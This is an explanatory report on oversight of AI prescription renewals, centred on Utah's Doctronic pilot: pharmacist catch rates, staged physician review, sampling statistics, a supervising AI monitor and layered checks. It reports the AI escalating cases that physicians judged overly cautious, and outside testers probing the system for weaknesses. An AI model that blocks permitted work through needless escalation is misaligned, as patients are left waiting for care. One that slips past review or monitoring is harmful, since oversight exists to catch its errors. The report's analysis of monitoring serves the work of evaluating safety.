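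In *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry*, Dean Franklin, Birch and colleagues (2009) looked for prescribing errors on one surgical ward in a UK teaching hospital for four weeks before and four weeks after the introduction of electronic prescribing. The ward pharmacist recorded errors during normal work. The researchers also reviewed patients' records afterwards, searched those records for warning signs of an error, and collected spontaneous reports.

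Two newer studies compared pharmacists working alone with pharmacists using a language model. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* used hospital outpatient prescriptions, and *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* used cases from 16 specialties.

In 2016, the Chicago Tribune ran the most realistic test. According to CJR, a physician wrote prescriptions for drugs that are dangerous together, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in Illinois and neighbouring states. The reporters used their real names, answered questions truthfully and noted whether anyone warned them.

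| Setting | Denominator | Caught by pharmacists without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| UK surgical ward before electronic prescribing | 135 errors found by any of the four methods | 36% |
| Same ward afterwards | 127 errors found by any of the four methods | 24% |
| Hospital outpatient prescriptions | Faulty prescriptions in the study | 55% |
| Cases from 16 specialties | Drug-related problems in the cases | 46% |
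| US community pharmacies | 255 pharmacies that received a dangerous pair | 48% gave an adequate warning |

None of these studies tested orders written by an AI. The ward and Tribune studies are also old, and covered human prescribers and the pharmacies of their day. The figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless, but none comes close to showing that pharmacists stop nearly every error. The two ward figures could be too high, because the denominator excludes errors that all four methods missed, or too low, if the pharmacist corrected some errors without recording them.

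Missing information can't explain the failures in the Tribune's test, because the reporters handed over both prescriptions. ProPublica reports that CVS pharmacies failed 63 per cent of the time and Walgreens almost a third of the time, which suggests that procedures or staffing affect the failure rate. CVS, Walgreens and Wal-Mart then promised improvements, so they may do better now.

Pharmacists told the Tribune that they filled hundreds of prescriptions a day and had little time, according to Northern Public Radio. In the outpatient study, pharmacists without AI took an average of 2.33 minutes to review a prescription and still missed 45 per cent of the faulty ones. At that pace, reviewing 300 prescriptions would take more than eleven and a half hours, not counting phone calls or time with patients.

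How pharmacists organise the review also affects how many improper prescriptions they find. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs, where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. They found 94 improper prescriptions among 39,798 with the usual method and 400 among 39,810 with a new one. If both batches contained improper prescriptions at about the same rate, pharmacists using the usual method caught no more than a quarter of those in their batch.

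The ward study also suggests that the number of complaints from pharmacists may be an unreliable measure of an AI's quality. Errors recorded by the pharmacist suggested that electronic prescribing had halved the risk of an error, but the review of patients' records suggested a reduction of only 12 per cent. If a clinic gets few calls from pharmacists about its chatbot, the chatbot may be good, or the pharmacists may be too busy to catch or report its errors.

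### Alerts that people dismiss

Pharmacy software can check every order for known interactions, but someone has to act on the alerts, and many are irrelevant to the patient. A man who takes lisinopril with a potassium supplement may trigger the same warning at every renewal. If his doctor has confirmed four times that his potassium is fine, the pharmacist will probably dismiss the fifth warning, even if his kidneys have since got worse.

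Hospitals try to prevent this by showing fewer alerts. The hospital that Savage and colleagues studied showed interaction warnings only for clinically significant combinations, and let prescribers override them. It had not switched on checks of drugs against allergies or laboratory results. This spared staff many pointless interruptions, but the researchers also heard doctors mention that penicillin allergy warnings were missing.

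AI can now select which orders or alerts a pharmacist sees. The editorial *When Silence Signals Safety* warns that staff may come to treat the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. For example, no alert appeared for the woman with the ibuprofen only because the software had no record of it.

AI can still help pharmacists a great deal. In the outpatient study, pharmacists with the language model caught 98 per cent of faulty prescriptions, with almost no change in false alarms, and took 1.12 minutes instead of 2.33. In the study of 16 specialties, pharmacists identified 61 per cent of problems with the model and 46 per cent without it, but the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant. Pharmacists did worse with the model on inappropriate dosing. A pharmacy should therefore test such a tool on its own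 prescriptions before using it to justify faster checking.

Prescribers can also override a pharmacist, so studies that count only the errors pharmacists notice can overstate how many they stop. *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay* examined how often prescribers overrode pharmacists' alerts on seven French wards. In *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues (2025) examined whether prescribers in Rotterdam resolved errors after a pharmacist advised them.

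### When the prescriber is an AI

A pharmacist usually sees an order after a physician or nurse has decided on it, but is the first professional to see a fully automated renewal. Errors that a clinician might have stopped now reach the pharmacy, so a pharmacist who catches the same share of errors would let more through unless the AI makes fewer of them. Easier renewals may also increase the number of orders, though many would replace renewals that a clinic would have sent.

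Savage and colleagues heard of a doctor who ordered methotrexate, used for cancer and arthritis, instead of methotrimeprazine, a sedating antipsychotic, probably by picking the next drug on a menu. A pharmacist who knows the patient has a fair chance of finding that odd. A faulty AI renewal is more likely to look routine, with the usual drug, dose and quantity, because the chatbot is only allowed to repeat an earlier prescription. It may be wrong because the patient now takes ibuprofen or has failing kidneys. Pharmacists are good at spotting strange doses and interactions, but a renewal service that follows its rules should produce few of those.

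A pharmacist who doubts an AI renewal may also have to call two doctors. Utah requires companies to label AI renewals for pharmacists, who can raise any of them with a Utah-licensed physician at Doctronic, according to Healthesystems. The company's physician is listed as the prescriber even in later phases, when the AI makes the decision alone, Nau told Drug Topics. That physician may never have spoken to the patient and may know only what the chatbot recorded. The patient's usual doctor may have the potassium result, but Nau warns that this doctor won't know about the renewal without looking for it.

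A label does not settle whether the order is valid in other states. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks how pharmacists should treat an AI renewal in a state that has not recognised AI prescribing. Pharmacists also have to distinguish authorised renewals from forgeries. Koul reports in *Chemists warn PM that fake AI prescriptions are enabling illegal drug sales* that an Indian chemists' association wants AI-generated prescriptions declared invalid because online sellers accept fake ones. The problem there is fraud rather than faulty prescribing, but it gives pharmacists another reason to want a reliable way to confirm where an order came from.

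Nobody seems to have tested whether pharmacists check an order more or less carefully when they know that an AI wrote it. The nearest experiments concern a later step, when pharmacists compare the tablets with the order. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, US pharmacists performed 100 mock checks with AI help and 100 without, and some of them saw how certain the AI was. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes a similar trial that tracked eye movements. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) varied when 50 pharmacists received the AI's advice. In all three, the AI assisted the pharmacist, so they are weak evidence of how pharmacists treat an AI prescriber.

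If a prescription is labelled as written by an AI, a pharmacist who distrusts AI might ask the patient more questions, while one who assumes the software has already checked everything might ask fewer. The effect could also change over time, since pharmacists are unlikely to give the five-hundredth labelled renewal as much attention as the first. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving pharmacists identical orders with planted errors and randomly labelling half of them as AI-written.

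### A framework based on risk

In August 2026, three hospital pharmacy researchers in Costa Rica proposed rules for such systems in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026). They want human review of an action to increase with how severe the harm could be, how hard it would be to reverse and how complex the monitoring is.

At the lower end, an AI could summarise a patient's medication history, point out missing blood tests or draft information for the patient. A pharmacist and a prescriber would both have to approve starting or stopping a drug, changing a dose, choosing an antibiotic or substituting one treatment for another. The proposal would also bar AI from independently starting, stopping or substantially changing high-risk treatments, including insulin, opioids, anticoagulants and chemotherapy.

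Before anyone acts on a recommendation, the system should show the data it used and any missing facts that could change the answer. If a critical fact is missing, the system should ask for it instead of recommending treatment. For lisinopril, the pharmacist might see that the last potassium test was 14 months ago and that the chatbot had not asked about painkillers. Seeing these gaps could help a community pharmacist more than a longer summary would, because they show what to ask the patient.

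The hospital would also record the AI's original output separately from the order that a professional authorised, along with the time and the software version. Existing pharmacy and safety committees could run the system, and pharmacists would have the power to restrict or halt a function. Otherwise, a pharmacist could reject the same faulty renewal every day but be unable to stop the chatbot from producing it again.

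Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that having a human reviewer is not enough to show that an AI prescribing workflow is safe. The catch rates above support this argument. A safety claim that relies on pharmacists reviewing every order also needs to include how many errors they catch under the planned workload.

The same argument is a problem for their own proposal, which relies heavily on review by pharmacists. They recognise that this could overload staff, and ask institutions to assess the workload beforehand and provide enough people. But some actions are too frequent for two professionals to approve each one. The Stanford insulin trial improved blood sugar by making small changes far more often than clinicians usually do. If a pharmacist and a prescriber had to approve each change, much of that benefit would probably disappear. Approving the patient's plan once would be more practical,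 although the proposal does not clearly allow it.

The proposal is also unclear about a renewal at the same dose, which neither starts nor changes treatment. Its general rule requires appropriate professional review of every action, so a pharmacist would presumably have to approve the lisinopril order, but a prescriber might not. The framework is an editorial proposal that nobody has yet validated in practice. It calls for trials that measure intercepted errors, patient outcomes, delays and pharmacists' workload to show whether the extra review is worthwhile.

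### How pharmacists have responded

Pharmacists disagree about AI renewals. Mohamed Jalloh, who sits on Drug Topics' editorial advisory board, told the magazine that letting AI authorise them would not be prudent, especially for mental health. A sudden event in a patient's life may require adjusting a psychiatric drug, and he doubts that a chatbot could handle this. But a chatbot could ask about such events, and a pharmacist who sees only the order wouldn't know about them.

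In Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight, and the Future* (2026), Nilesh Desai, chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami's medical school, calls a renewal an important clinical checkpoint. He would let AI gather information, apply a protocol and identify exceptions, but wants qualified professionals to oversee decisions to continue or stop treatment. Such oversight could mean signing off on every order or supervising a protocol.

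Some of the annoyance concerns who gets permission to prescribe. A speaker quoted by Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a pharmacist who can't renew a patient's drug and instead hands the patient a phone to ask the AI. In Idaho, he says, the pharmacist could have written the prescription. Nau likewise hopes that pharmacists will get at least as much authority as an AI that knows less about the patient. Pharmacists have a professional interest in this argument, but the argument is strong where they can measure blood pressure and question the patient in person.

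Others worry about blame. Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association, a British body, warned in October 2026 that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). In a survey by Britain's Royal College of Pharmacy, almost three-quarters of respondents had some concerns about AI in pharmacy, but 49 per cent felt positive about it (Krol, 2026, *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice*). That 49 per cent was only 69 people, and the survey covered AI in general rather than renewals.

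### A check with limited capacity

Pharmacists already provide a safeguard, because they can question an AI renewal, refuse it or talk to the patient. But pharmacies set their staffing for orders that a clinician had usually considered first. A company that removes the clinician and counts on the pharmacist to compensate is asking pharmacists to do more checking than they do now.

A chatbot may still save some pharmacies time, since they often spend hours contacting clinics about expired prescriptions and could avoid many of those calls. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page mentions anecdotal reports that some pharmacists find the service convenient. Nau expects a smaller benefit, because many patients learn that they have no refills left only from the pharmacy, which may then contact their usual doctor anyway.

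Careful checking could easily use up the time saved. Suppose a pharmacy receives 60 AI renewals a day, the pharmacist spends one extra minute on each, and three need a ten-minute call. That adds an hour and a half of work a day, while the clinic that used to handle these renewals no longer spends any time on them. US pharmacies generally earn a fee when they dispense a drug, so one that refuses an unsafe renewal may earn nothing. An AI company that relies on pharmacists could pay them for each renewal they review, whether or not they fill it, and provide a phone number that a clinician answers promptly.

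## Staged release and sampling: the Utah prescription pilot

In a staged release, physicians check less of an AI's work as evidence builds up. At first, a physician approves every case before it takes effect. Later, the AI acts by itself and a physician reads every case afterwards. Finally, physicians read only a sample.

A clinic that works this way should decide in advance what the AI must achieve before supervision loosens and what would tighten it again, because without a rule for tightening, supervision will probably only loosen. For example, the clinic might require 1,000 reviewed renewals without a serious error before moving to sampling, and go back to approving every order for a drug after one serious error with that drug.

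Utah's pilot with Doctronic is unusually well documented because the state has published its agreement with the company and much of the argument that followed.

### What the state agreed to

The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The published copy has "draft" in its title but has signatures from October 23 and 24, 2025. The agreement runs for twelve months, and the state may extend it once for up to twelve more. The state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic if the company follows the terms.

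The AI may renew about 190 common medicines, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, inhalers and birth control. It may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has prescribed it before. It may not start a drug, change a treatment, or renew controlled substances or injections. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

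Lisinopril is on the list, so the woman with the sore knee could use the service. She would open a free account and prove her identity through an outside company, so that she can't collect the same drug under several accounts. She would then photograph her pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name is hers, and looks her up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

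Otherwise the chatbot asks her why she takes lisinopril and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses, blood tests, and other medicines and supplements. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, software then screens for interactions using a commercial drug database. Her ibuprofen should come up at this point if she thinks of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine.

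The AI must refer a case to a physician if the case falls outside guidelines, looks complicated or contains conflicting information. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for these referrals but doesn't specify them. Patients can ask for a physician at any time. Pharmacists see a label on each AI renewal and can send the renewal to a Doctronic physician.

### What a prescription record leaves out

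Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed, so a drug that a hospital stopped last week can still look active. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, lists what a full health record would add, including laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes.

The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the full record. It noted that about 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that such a requirement could shut out the people the pilot is most likely to help. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their health record or take a free telehealth appointment, and note why any patients decline.

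The office also argued that ordinary renewals often rest on little information. Covering clinicians approve many of them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. This is a fair point about the standard of comparison, but the memo concedes that it isn't a complete defence. A pharmacist usually meets the patient, and changes over time matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

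The memo also argues, less convincingly, that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes lisinopril, metformin and levothyroxine, and physicians normally order periodic blood tests for patients on all three.

The office proposed more safeguards for some riskier drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients taking clopidogrel or the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. Their first fill would last only 30 days, and they would see a physician at about day 90. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that one drug has been removed from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*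 (2026) reports two.

### Three phases

The agreement sets out the physicians' review as follows.

| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Everyone after that |
| Physicians review | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Every renewal, afterwards | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, monthly |
| Measures | AI approval rate; agreement with physicians; technical success | The same, plus escalations requested by patients and pharmacists | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

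Press accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to and on the second phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on a Politico report, says physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement refers only to the first 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes it the same way. The list sorts drugs into at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean at least 2,250 checks before the AI could act alone.

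Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in phase two. But under the agreement, physicians review every phase-two case, and 10 per cent is the upper end of the sampling range for phase three. The state can amend the agreement in writing, but the changes proposed in May did not alter the phases, so this report uses the agreement's figures.

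The agreement doesn't set a passing score for any of its measures. In its April reply to the licensing board, the state added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, so 250 patients are not enough by themselves. The state can also change or cancel the pilot at any time. But outsiders can't tell how often physicians must agree with the AI for it to advance, or which events would return it to an earlier phase. The approval rate is also an odd measure of success, since an AI could raise it by approving renewals it should have questioned.

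### The first results

In May, the state published a data sheet with results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report percentages from it, but neither gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The table converts the percentages to rates per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
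|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal (72%) | 720 |
| First physician agrees (91% of those) | 655 |
| Only the second physician agrees (bringing the total to 97%) | 43 |
| Neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI escalates the case (28%) | 280 |
| Physician finds the escalation appropriate (69% of those) | 193 |
| Physician finds it overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

When the first physician did not agree, they usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case and most of the time thought the request was unnecessary.

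The 91 per cent agreement rate is more informative than the 97 per cent rate because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. This review could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also read the 655 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some. The state's slides report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two physicians who read the same incomplete interview can easily miss the same thing.

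Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The company has an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the physicians' judgements wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation, which includes checking the reported data.

The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so a case could count as agreement even if the AI had never asked about painkillers. A well-informed physician still cannot tell from a renewal whether the patient's potassium will rise next month, so someone has to monitor the patient to find out.

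About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its AI and its physicians disagreed as "minor-to-moderate" at most. These ratings are better evidence about the AI than the lack of incidents, because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches a patient. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the department thought the system's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

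A cautious AI is safer, but of the 280 patients it escalated, about 87 waited for a physician they did not need. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's AI office wrote in the data sheet that less caution would eventually improve access to care, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen."

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. So despite headlines about autonomous prescribing, a physician had approved every AI renewal before it went to a pharmacy. If a shortage of patients caused the delay, phase two would take more than two years at the same pace, longer than the agreement could last even with its extension. If the state was holding the pilot back to gather more evidence, the delay suggests that the staging works.

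### The licensing board objects

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the service. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, watch for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. They warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

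The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care, because physicians had vetted the plan before launch and a physician was reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future pilots. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and that the board may issue such letters only through public meetings.

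The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that members voted unanimously on May 21 to ratify the letter and agreed to meet the AI office about regulating the pilots. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said that an AI can only be as good as the information it gets, and that patients leave things out, sometimes unintentionally.

The board's complaint about being left out is hard to dispute, since the parties had signed the agreement more than two months before the state announced it in January. Its clinical argument describes how renewals should work, but many clinics handle them differently. The state's reply doesn't fully answer that argument, because the board feared renewals without a clinician's judgement and the state defended the phase in which a clinician still approves each one. The pilot is supposed to show whether the later phases are safe, which is still unknown.

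Other groups also raised concerns. In May, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told the AI office that renewal is not an administrative task that can safely be treated as low risk for automation. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a letter to require strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had since formed a working group with the board.

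### What 250 clean cases would prove

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the AI might never make one, or the sample might have contained none by chance. If the serious error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*, which gives roughly 3 divided by *n*.

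This upper bound is about 1.2 per cent for 250 cases, 0.3 per cent for 1,000 cases, and 0.24 per cent for all 1,250 cases in the first two phases. An AI that made no serious errors in phase one could therefore still make as many as 120 in 10,000 renewals. This is a pessimistic estimate, but phase one alone cannot rule it out.

An AI that makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals has a 78 per cent chance of getting through 250 cases without any. Even one that makes ten per 1,000 would do so about 8 per cent of the time. Phase one is therefore likely to catch gross faults, such as a chatbot that reads doses wrongly, but could easily miss rare ones.

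These figures assume that the reviewing physician notices every serious error. If physicians notice only half, the bound after 250 clean reviews doubles to about 2.4 per cent. A miss rate that high would not be surprising, since clinicians in experiments often miss wrong AI advice and pharmacists often miss faulty prescriptions.

The bound is also an average over all the drugs that patients renew. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians will have seen many drugs once or not at all. If 2 per cent of the patients take apixaban, that is five people, and five renewals without a serious error are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 45 per cent. Requiring a minimum number of reviews for each class of drugs, as in the version Becker's reported, would have been slower but much more informative. The state could still add such a minimum for the riskier classes.

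### How sampling finds errors

In phase three, physicians do not review most renewals. If the AI makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals and physicians read a random 10 per cent, it will take 10,000 renewals on average before a physician reads a serious error. By then, the AI will have made about ten.

| Share reviewed afterwards | Renewals before a reviewer reads a serious error | Serious errors by then | Serious errors by then, if reviewers notice half |
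|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 20 | 40 |

These are averages, and actual results can be much worse by chance. After 10,000 renewals with 10 per cent sampling, there is still a 37 per cent chance that no serious error has turned up in the sample.

The number of patients affected before the first sampled error depends only on the share reviewed, not on how common the errors are. If a software update causes a serious error in 2 per cent of renewals, a 10 per cent sample will include one after about 500 renewals instead of 10,000, but ten patients will again have been affected. Sampling is therefore good at stopping a common fault before it reaches hundreds of people, but it does little to protect the first few patients and is very slow to find rare errors.

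Finding an error late can still help the patient. Someone with a 90-day supply may have two months of tablets left when the monthly review reveals the mistake, and a physician can call them. But the call would come too late for a patient who starts bleeding in the first week. This is a good reason to limit the first fill of a blood thinner to 30 days and to review those renewals within a day or two.

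Reviewing a fixed percentage of renewals also gives the least assurance when a service is small. If Doctronic handled 400 renewals a month, a 5 per cent sample would be 20 charts. Even if reviewers found no serious errors in those charts, the serious error rate could still be as high as nearly 14 per cent. At 100,000 renewals, a 10 per cent sample would be 10,000 charts, and finding no serious errors in them would lower that upper limit to 0.03 per cent. A small service should set a minimum number of reviews, and a large one could review a smaller share.

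Physicians can also choose which renewals to review according to risk. Suppose that half of all serious errors occur in the riskiest tenth of renewals, such as those for blood thinners. Reviewing all of that tenth takes about as much work as reviewing a 10 per cent random sample, but the physician will see the first serious error after about two have occurred instead of ten. But nobody would review the other half of the errors. The woman with the unrecorded ibuprofen looks like a low-risk patient, so only a random sample could include her. A clinic should therefore spend most of its reviewing time on risky cases and the rest on cases chosen at random.

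### When the system changes

All of these calculations hold only if the AI stays the same. Doctronic plans to keep improving its system, and its agreement with the state provides for this. If the company loosens the rules for escalation, the new version will automatically renew some prescriptions that the old one would have sent to a physician. The physicians in phase one reviewed few renewals of that kind, so their 91 per cent agreement doesn't apply to these renewals.

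Doctronic also hopes to add drugs. Its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that he would like to include injectables such as GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. In the JAMA Health Forum commentary, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool that would once have faced closer scrutiny. The obvious remedy is to start new drugs and major software changes in phase one while the older renewals continue in phase three. This would take longer, but reviewing another few hundred cases seems a modest burden.

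Utah's newer pilots have some of the controls that Doctronic's lacked at the start. Nolla Health began offering AI prescriptions for acne on October 5, 2026. Unlike Doctronic's renewals, these can be a patient's first prescription. According to HealthDay, physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand, the next 400 patients' afterwards in weekly reviews, and then at least 10 per cent each month. If the first 100 reviews find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent. That would be alarming for blood thinners but is easier to accept for eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

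Another company, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. At first, clinicians will review refills before patients receive them. In later phases, they will review them only afterwards. HealthDay reports that August needs written permission from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Requiring permission is a clearer condition than a patient count, though regulators must still decide how much evidence is enough.

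### Following patients after release

When Utah launched the Doctronic pilot, it promised to track safety, adherence, access and cost, according to the state Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state and Doctronic later agreed to collect the core safety measures first and most measures of benefit in later phases. By about the third month, the state had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

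Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the numbers of renewals and refusals, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only if it learns of the harm. A patient hospitalized with kidney failure may never think to tell the company, and the hospital may not know who renewed the lisinopril. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. The state could learn more by calling a random sample of patients after a month, or by comparing renewals with hospital records.

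Comparing outcomes would take many more patients than the first two phases will include. Suppose that 1 in 200 patients on conventional renewals goes to hospital with a drug-related problem within three months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group. People who choose an AI service may also be healthier, or have less access to care, than those who don't, and researchers would have to adjust for this. Random assignment would solve this problem, but the agreement doesn't provide for it.

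Some developers hope that a second AI can monitor the first. Doctronic's agreement already provides for a language model to review every patient interaction. ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's health research agency ARPA-H to build AI agents that manage heart disease, also plans to have one AI supervise the clinical one. A supervising AI is attractive because it can read every case. Even if it detected only 30 per cent of serious errors, it would flag its first after about three had occurred, whereas a physician who caught every serious error but read only a tenth of the renewals would flag one after about ten.

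But a supervisor that reads only the transcript will miss a painkiller the patient forgot to mention. It will also raise false alarms. If it flagged 2 per cent of sound renewals, physicians would have to review about 200 of these for every 10,000 renewals, along with perhaps three real errors. After a few weeks, they might start to dismiss its warnings. They would also have to read a random sample of the cases it didn't flag.

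## Whether several partial checks add up to a safe one

A company that lets an AI renew prescriptions within written limits, backed by a pharmacist and an audit, expects each check to stop some of the errors that the others miss. Safety specialists usually explain this with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed from 1990 onwards. As Perneger explains in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), each barrier between a hazard and the patient is a slice of cheese, and each weakness in it is a hole. The holes open and close at random. When they line up, the hazard gets through every slice and harms the patient.

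Some holes are mistakes by frontline staff. Others, called latent failures, start further back, for example with a poor management decision or badly designed technology, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*. A latent failure can make a hole in the same place in several slices, so holes don't always open at random. Perneger surveyed 85 people, most of them in health policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make care safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole and 32 per cent chose adding a slice. Both answers fit the model, but adding a slice doesn't help if its holes are in the same places as the old ones.

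### The arithmetic of layers

If an AI gets a share *e* of its cases wrong, and the checks have catch rates *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the share of cases that reach patients wrong is:

*e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × …

Three weak checks can together stop more errors than one stronger check. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI gets 2 per cent of its prescription renewals wrong. Software that enforces the written rules stops 50 per cent of the errors, a second AI that reads the transcript stops 30 per cent of the rest, and a pharmacist stops 20 per cent of what remains. Errors would then reach patients in 2% × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 per cent, of renewals. With a single reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors, the figure would be 0.8 per cent.

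The formula is right if the clinic measures each catch rate on the errors that reach that check. More often, a clinic has rates from separate tests. Multiplying those assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an error the software missed is no harder for the pharmacist to spot than any other.

A rate from one setting may also not apply in another. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, similarly estimates in *Independent Double Checks* that a second person who detects 95 per cent of errors can cut an error rate from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But 95 per cent is near the top of the range in its table of studies, where some second checks caught a third of the errors or fewer.

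### A wrong list that every check shares

Now suppose that half of the AI's errors come from a wrong medication list that the software, the second AI and the pharmacist all rely on. None of the three can catch those errors, though they catch the others as often as before. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once.

| Check | Reach patients wrong if checks are independent | Reach patients wrong if half the errors come from the list |
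|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Three layers | 0.56% | 1.28% |
| One reviewer who reads the same record | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| One clinician who takes a fresh history | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The clinician in the last row still catches 60 per cent of all errors, because asking the patient can reveal a mistake in the list. The three layers let through more than twice as many errors as the formula predicted. They now catch only 25, 10 and about 5 per cent of the errors that reach them. The layers still do slightly better than the reviewer who reads the same record, so this result doesn't justify going back to sign-off.

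With these figures, the clinician does better than the layers once the list causes more than one in six of the errors. More checks that use the list would barely help, because the rate could never fall below 1 per cent. But suppose a pharmacy technician phones each patient, asks only what they take, and catches half of the errors in the lists. Adding that call to the layers brings the rate down to 0.78 per cent, slightly below the clinician's, even though the technician doesn't assess the renewal. A check's value therefore depends on whether it adds independent information, and repeating the whole task is only one way to get it.

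ISMP draws a similar distinction for human errors. A colleague who separately recalculates a dose will rarely repeat a nurse's arithmetic mistake, but may well misread the same badly designed label that the nurse misread, even when checking independently.

When a clinic tests its layers, it should include cases in which the record itself is wrong. If it plants only wrong doses, which anyone can see on the order, its catch rates will look good but it won't learn whether the layers catch wrong lists.

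### Checks that look for different things

The formula can also overestimate how many errors get through. Suppose half of all errors are wrong doses and half are drug interactions. One check finds every wrong dose but no interactions, and another does the reverse. Each has a catch rate of 50 per cent, so by the formula a quarter of the errors should get through, but together the two checks catch them all.

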